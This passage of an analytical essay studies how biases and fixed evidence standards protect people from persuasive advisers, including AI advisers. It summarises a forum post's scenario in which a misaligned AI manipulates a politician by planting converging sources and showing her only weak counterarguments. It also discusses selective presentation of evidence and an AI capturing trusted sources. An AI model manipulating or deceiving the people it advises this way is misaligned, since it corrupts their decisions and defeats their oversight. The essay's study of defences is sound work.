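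Some important decisions also come only once. An adviser can't practice on them, so it has to guess how a person will respond from how she handled smaller ones, and she may well be more careful when the stakes are high.

An adviser can make up for some of this by learning from other people. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people report their opinions afterwards. That would give a new model a good idea of how people usually resist before it talked to any particular user. The user would then reveal more by questioning what the model told her. According to MIT Sloan, a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG found that when they checked a language model's answers, it responded by arguing harder, even when it was wrong. This shows that checking can set off more persuasion, but not that the model had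 worked out anyone's bias.

Differences between people's biases can be a serious obstacle to a persuasive adviser or almost no obstacle, depending on how many people have to agree. Suppose an adviser has a 20% chance of persuading each of ten officials, independently of the others. If any one of them can grant what it wants, it succeeds 89% of the time. If all ten have to agree, its chance is about one in ten million. Sharing an adviser would make the officials' errors less independent, which would raise the chance of persuading all ten.

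### When the adviser can't regain its influence

Even a superhuman prosecutor can't win a conviction from a judge whose λ is below one third and who decides once, after reading the whole file. But the judge's resistance doesn't improve her verdicts.

An adviser that can't commit to how it will report faces a different obstacle. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a leader who wants a firm to invest in her country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing, and it invests 2 only if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good. The leader commissions a report from the central bank, but there is some chance that she can secretly choose what the report says.

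| Chance that the bank is independent | Leader's best report | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | partly informative | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Two thirds | reveals the truth | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Just below two thirds | uninformative | 1.00 | 0.25 |

With no report, the firm would make a profit of 0.25. A somewhat unreliable bank helps the firm, because the leader has to tell the firm more to overcome its suspicion. If the bank is slightly less reliable than that, the firm won't make the large investment even if the report is designed to reveal everything.

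Conservatism makes it even harder for an unreliable adviser to persuade. The chance of a secret revision needed to stop the prosecutor from winning convictions falls from one third with a Bayesian judge to one ninth with a conservative judge (λ = 0.5). A bias can therefore add a lot to the protection that comes from an adviser's lack of credibility. The firm's suspicion, however, follows from what it knows about the leader's motives, so it is not a bias and would remain if the firm became perfectly rational.

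An AI adviser might still earn credibility by being useful. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. After her state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, she starts listening to the AI. Later, the AI wants her to believe that a loyal adviser is undermining her. Over the next month, she sees a think-tank report, a stream of emails from constituents and a remark by her chief of staff, all of which trace back to the AI in some way. When she asks it for opposing evidence, it shows her the weakest counterarguments.

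A commenter on the post doubts that such an AI would have extreme influence, arguing that human technical advisers also exaggerate the threats in their own fields and have political biases, and democracies have survived them. The post's author replies that human advisers reached fewer decision-makers, who still did most of the thinking about whether to believe them. The commenter grants that people may be tempted to defer to a much more capable AI on every question, but considers that a problem of deference rather than persuasion.

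A high threshold or a low λ affects what a receiver does when she weighs evidence. If she hands the decision to the adviser because it is usually right, she no longer weighs the evidence, so her bias cannot protect her.

### Influence without more truth

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because without it an adapting adviser would often leave the receiver better informed. The earlier results support this premise only in part. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor never gains more by presenting honest evidence in stages than he would against a Bayesian judge, and a judge with λ = 0.5 keeps more than half of her benefit when he uses many weak tests.

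Selecting evidence can do far more damage. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests, as a hunch, that an AI could often persuade people by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, without lying outright. In the courtroom, for example, suppose a test is right 75% of the time, so that an incriminating result favours guilt three to one. The prosecutor runs it several times in private and shows only the incriminating results to the judge, who assumes there were no others.

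A Bayesian who makes this mistake convicts after one such result. A judge with λ = 0.5 who updates after each result needs two.

| Tests the prosecutor runs | Innocent defendants convicted, Bayesian judge | Innocent defendants convicted, judge with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 6% |
| 5 | 76% | 37% |
| 10 | 94% | 76% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 98% |

With two tests, her conservatism protects nearly all the innocent defendants whom the Bayesian would convict, but with twenty it protects almost none. The prosecutor doesn't need to know her λ, because he can keep showing her genuine incriminating results until she convicts.

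Her main mistake here was arguably failing to ask what he left out. A judge who knew how many tests he had run would be much harder to fool, whether or not she was conservative. Conservatism therefore gives little protection by itself. The judge also has to notice selection, recognise copies of the same report and avoid over-reacting to weak evidence. An adviser needs only one weakness it can exploit, and it can look for a different one in each person.

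The argument's conclusion therefore still holds, even though its first premise is wrong about accuracy and its fourth is true only for some receivers. People can rely on a bias as a safeguard only if they know in advance how strong it is, how it behaves over many messages and which other errors come with it. They don't know this about themselves, and a capable adviser might learn it before they do.

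### The same bias blocks honest advice

Stubbornness can also hurt the receiver when the adviser is on her side. Azrieli and Das give an example in which both want exactly the same thing. A claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the receiver can bet on either or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 2, and staying out pays 0, so she bets only when she is at least two thirds sure.

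Suppose the adviser shows the receiver conclusive proof. A Bayesian would bet correctly and earn 1. A conservative updater moves her belief from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5λ. If λ is less than one third, this is below the two thirds she needs in order to bet, so she stays out whichever way the proof points and gains nothing from perfect advice.

The honest adviser can repeat the evidence. With λ = 0.3, the first showing raises her belief to 0.65 and the second to about 0.76, so she bets. With λ = 0.1, she needs four showings. An honest adviser therefore needs repetition to be useful to her, but repetition also lets a self-interested sender wear down her resistance. If she reads everything and then judges once, neither can persuade her to bet. Azrieli and Das also prove that when the adviser shares the receiver's aims, no bias can make the advice more valuable than it would be to a Bayesian.

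Honest advisers often have only imperfect evidence, and then even moderate conservatism can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an independent laboratory supplies the evidence in some of the judge's cases, and its test incriminates every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in six. An incriminating result makes guilt two thirds likely. A Bayesian judge convicts on that result and is right in 87.5% of these cases, while a judge with λ = 0.5 acquits everyone and is right in 75%.

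Her bias therefore leaves her 12.5 percentage points worse off when the laboratory supplies the evidence, and about 17 points better off when an informed prosecutor supplies one stronger report. If the laboratory supplied the evidence in more than four cases in seven, she would do better as a Bayesian. As AI advisers get better at giving honest help, a general habit of discounting their advice will do more harm.

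People can also lose their distrust of AI advice because it puts them at a disadvantage. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that people who distrust very competent AI systems will lose out to people who trust them, because their distrust slows them down. A politician whose rivals all act on good AI advice has a strong reason to become less skeptical, even if her skepticism would have protected her from the one piece of advice that was seriously harmful.

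### Three tests for a protection

Three questions help to separate protections that might last from those that probably won't:

- To get past it, does the sender have to tell the receiver more that is true?
- Does it hold against many messages?
- Would it still work if the sender were much more capable?

Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, study protections that fail the last of these by design. Their opening example is a man who wants to enter a full bar. The hostess reveals which lie to use by telling him that he can come in only if he is meeting a friend inside, so he says that he is.

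A listener can sometimes choose conditions that guide only the people it wants to accept to a successful lie. Suppose a committee wants to hire candidates whose preferences among three plans, a, b and c, are consistent. It can't check what they say, and every candidate is willing to lie. The committee announces four conditions, and only consistent rankings that don't put b in the middle meet all four.

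Bob's true ranking is a, then b, then c. One condition requires anyone who prefers a to both b and c to prefer c to b, so Bob says he prefers c to b and passes. Carol's preferences are inconsistent because she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The condition she violates requires her to put a above c. That change gives her Bob's true ranking, which the committee rejects, and she doesn't try again. The committee accepts every candidate with consistent preferences and no others.

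This works only because Carol starts from the truth and changes only what the broken rule tells her to. In other cases the listener can trap undeserving speakers in what Glazer and Rubinstein call a "circle of lies", where each false story the rules suggest is the true story of another speaker whom the rules also reject. But a fully rational speaker would read all the conditions, choose answers that satisfy them, and pass regardless of the truth.

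Glazer and Rubinstein tried such rules on people who had taken a game theory course. Participants first answered three questions about their bedtime, their taste in cake and their date of birth. To enter a lottery, they then had to give answers that met six conditions, knowing that nobody could check whether the answers were true. Under one set of rules, 81% of those whose true answers qualified got into the lottery, compared with 34% of those whom the rules should have kept out. Those in the second group who succeeded took a median of five and a half minutes. There are only eight possible sets of answers, so a computer could try them all immediately.

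A rule could in principle rest on a problem that is hard for machines too. Glazer and Rubinstein mention earlier work by Kamien and Zemel, who tied the difficulty of compound lying to a famous result in computer science. The result shows that deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together is among the hardest problems in a very large class. But this result concerns the worst cases, and an interviewer has no guarantee that her questions are among them.

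Accidental stubbornness protects better than Carol's committee in one respect. If the prosecutor has only one report and can't forge it, then however clever he is, he can overcome the judge's bias only by giving her more information. But the bias stops him completely only while he doesn't know about it, and it may fail if he can repeat reports, copy them or select which ones to show her. How well it works against many messages depends on how she handles the file, which she probably hasn't thought about.

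### Refusing to follow the argument

Some people protect themselves by refusing to let arguments move them at all. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) defends this habit. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to those. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were just as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

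Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way, and a receiver should stay at their prior. Such a receiver has not under-reacted, because a Bayesian wouldn't have moved either.

The habit of ignoring an adviser's arguments holds up well against many messages, since a thousand arguments that each carry no evidence carry none together. It also holds up against a more capable arguer, because the reason to ignore an adviser's arguments grows stronger as the adviser gets better at making falsehoods convincing. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, similarly concludes that if AI became extremely persuasive without being reliably truthful, people would have reason to doubt any belief they had reached through argument, including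 the true ones.

This habit has a serious drawback, because it keeps a person's errors in place as firmly as her true beliefs. Alexander notes that in some circles, the strange idea people refuse to hear is that astrology doesn't work. He says that people who never develop the habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

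There is also a way around this defence, because a person who ignores arguments still has to believe someone. Alexander, for example, believes the professors. An adviser that can't persuade such a person by argument can try to become the source she trusts, or to control what she hears from the sources she already trusts. If an AI assistant summarises the professors' work for her, refusing to argue with strangers doesn't protect her from a misleading summary.

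### Fixed standards of evidence

Alexander's other example is medicine. Responsible doctors won't trust a new treatment, however plausible it sounds, until it has gone through repeated studies and reviews, and institutions exist to sift the results. These doctors have chosen what evidence will persuade them, even though their resistance looks like stubbornness.

The judge could choose something similar. Suppose her court makes the prosecutor register every test before he runs it, combines all the results correctly and convicts only if together they favour guilt by at least nine to one. His best investigation then gives the same results as a single report to a judge with λ = 0.5. The court does the calculation, so her personal λ no longer matters. Presenting the evidence in stages gains him nothing, and he can't hide the tests that went against him.

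This standard passes all three tests if the court can enforce it. Unlike in the cases of the bar and the hiring committee, it applies to evidence, which the prosecutor can't make up, rather than to his words. Even if he knows the standard perfectly, he still has to meet it. If he can forge results or run unregistered tests, the standard again depends on catching him, and a more capable sender would be more dangerous.

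Like the bias, a fixed standard would lead the court to reject some honest advice, including the laboratory's test, which favours guilt by only six to one. But the court can lower the standard for a laboratory with no stake in the verdict, or ask it for a second test. A person with a λ of 0.5 can't adjust it to the source as precisely.

Rules can also limit the adviser's behaviour directly. One possible rule would hold the AI to human speed and message length, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached experts matched an AI under those limits. Such a rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. However, it brings the AI down only to the level of a skilled human, and a more capable system might do more with fewer words.

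A capable adviser can also argue for an exception. A report that makes guilt 70% likely falls short of the court's standard, but a judge who thinks for herself will see that the defendant is probably guilty. If she can waive the standard whenever a case seems clear, the prosecutor only needs to make the case seem clear to her. The standard is safer if only people the adviser isn't advising can waive it.
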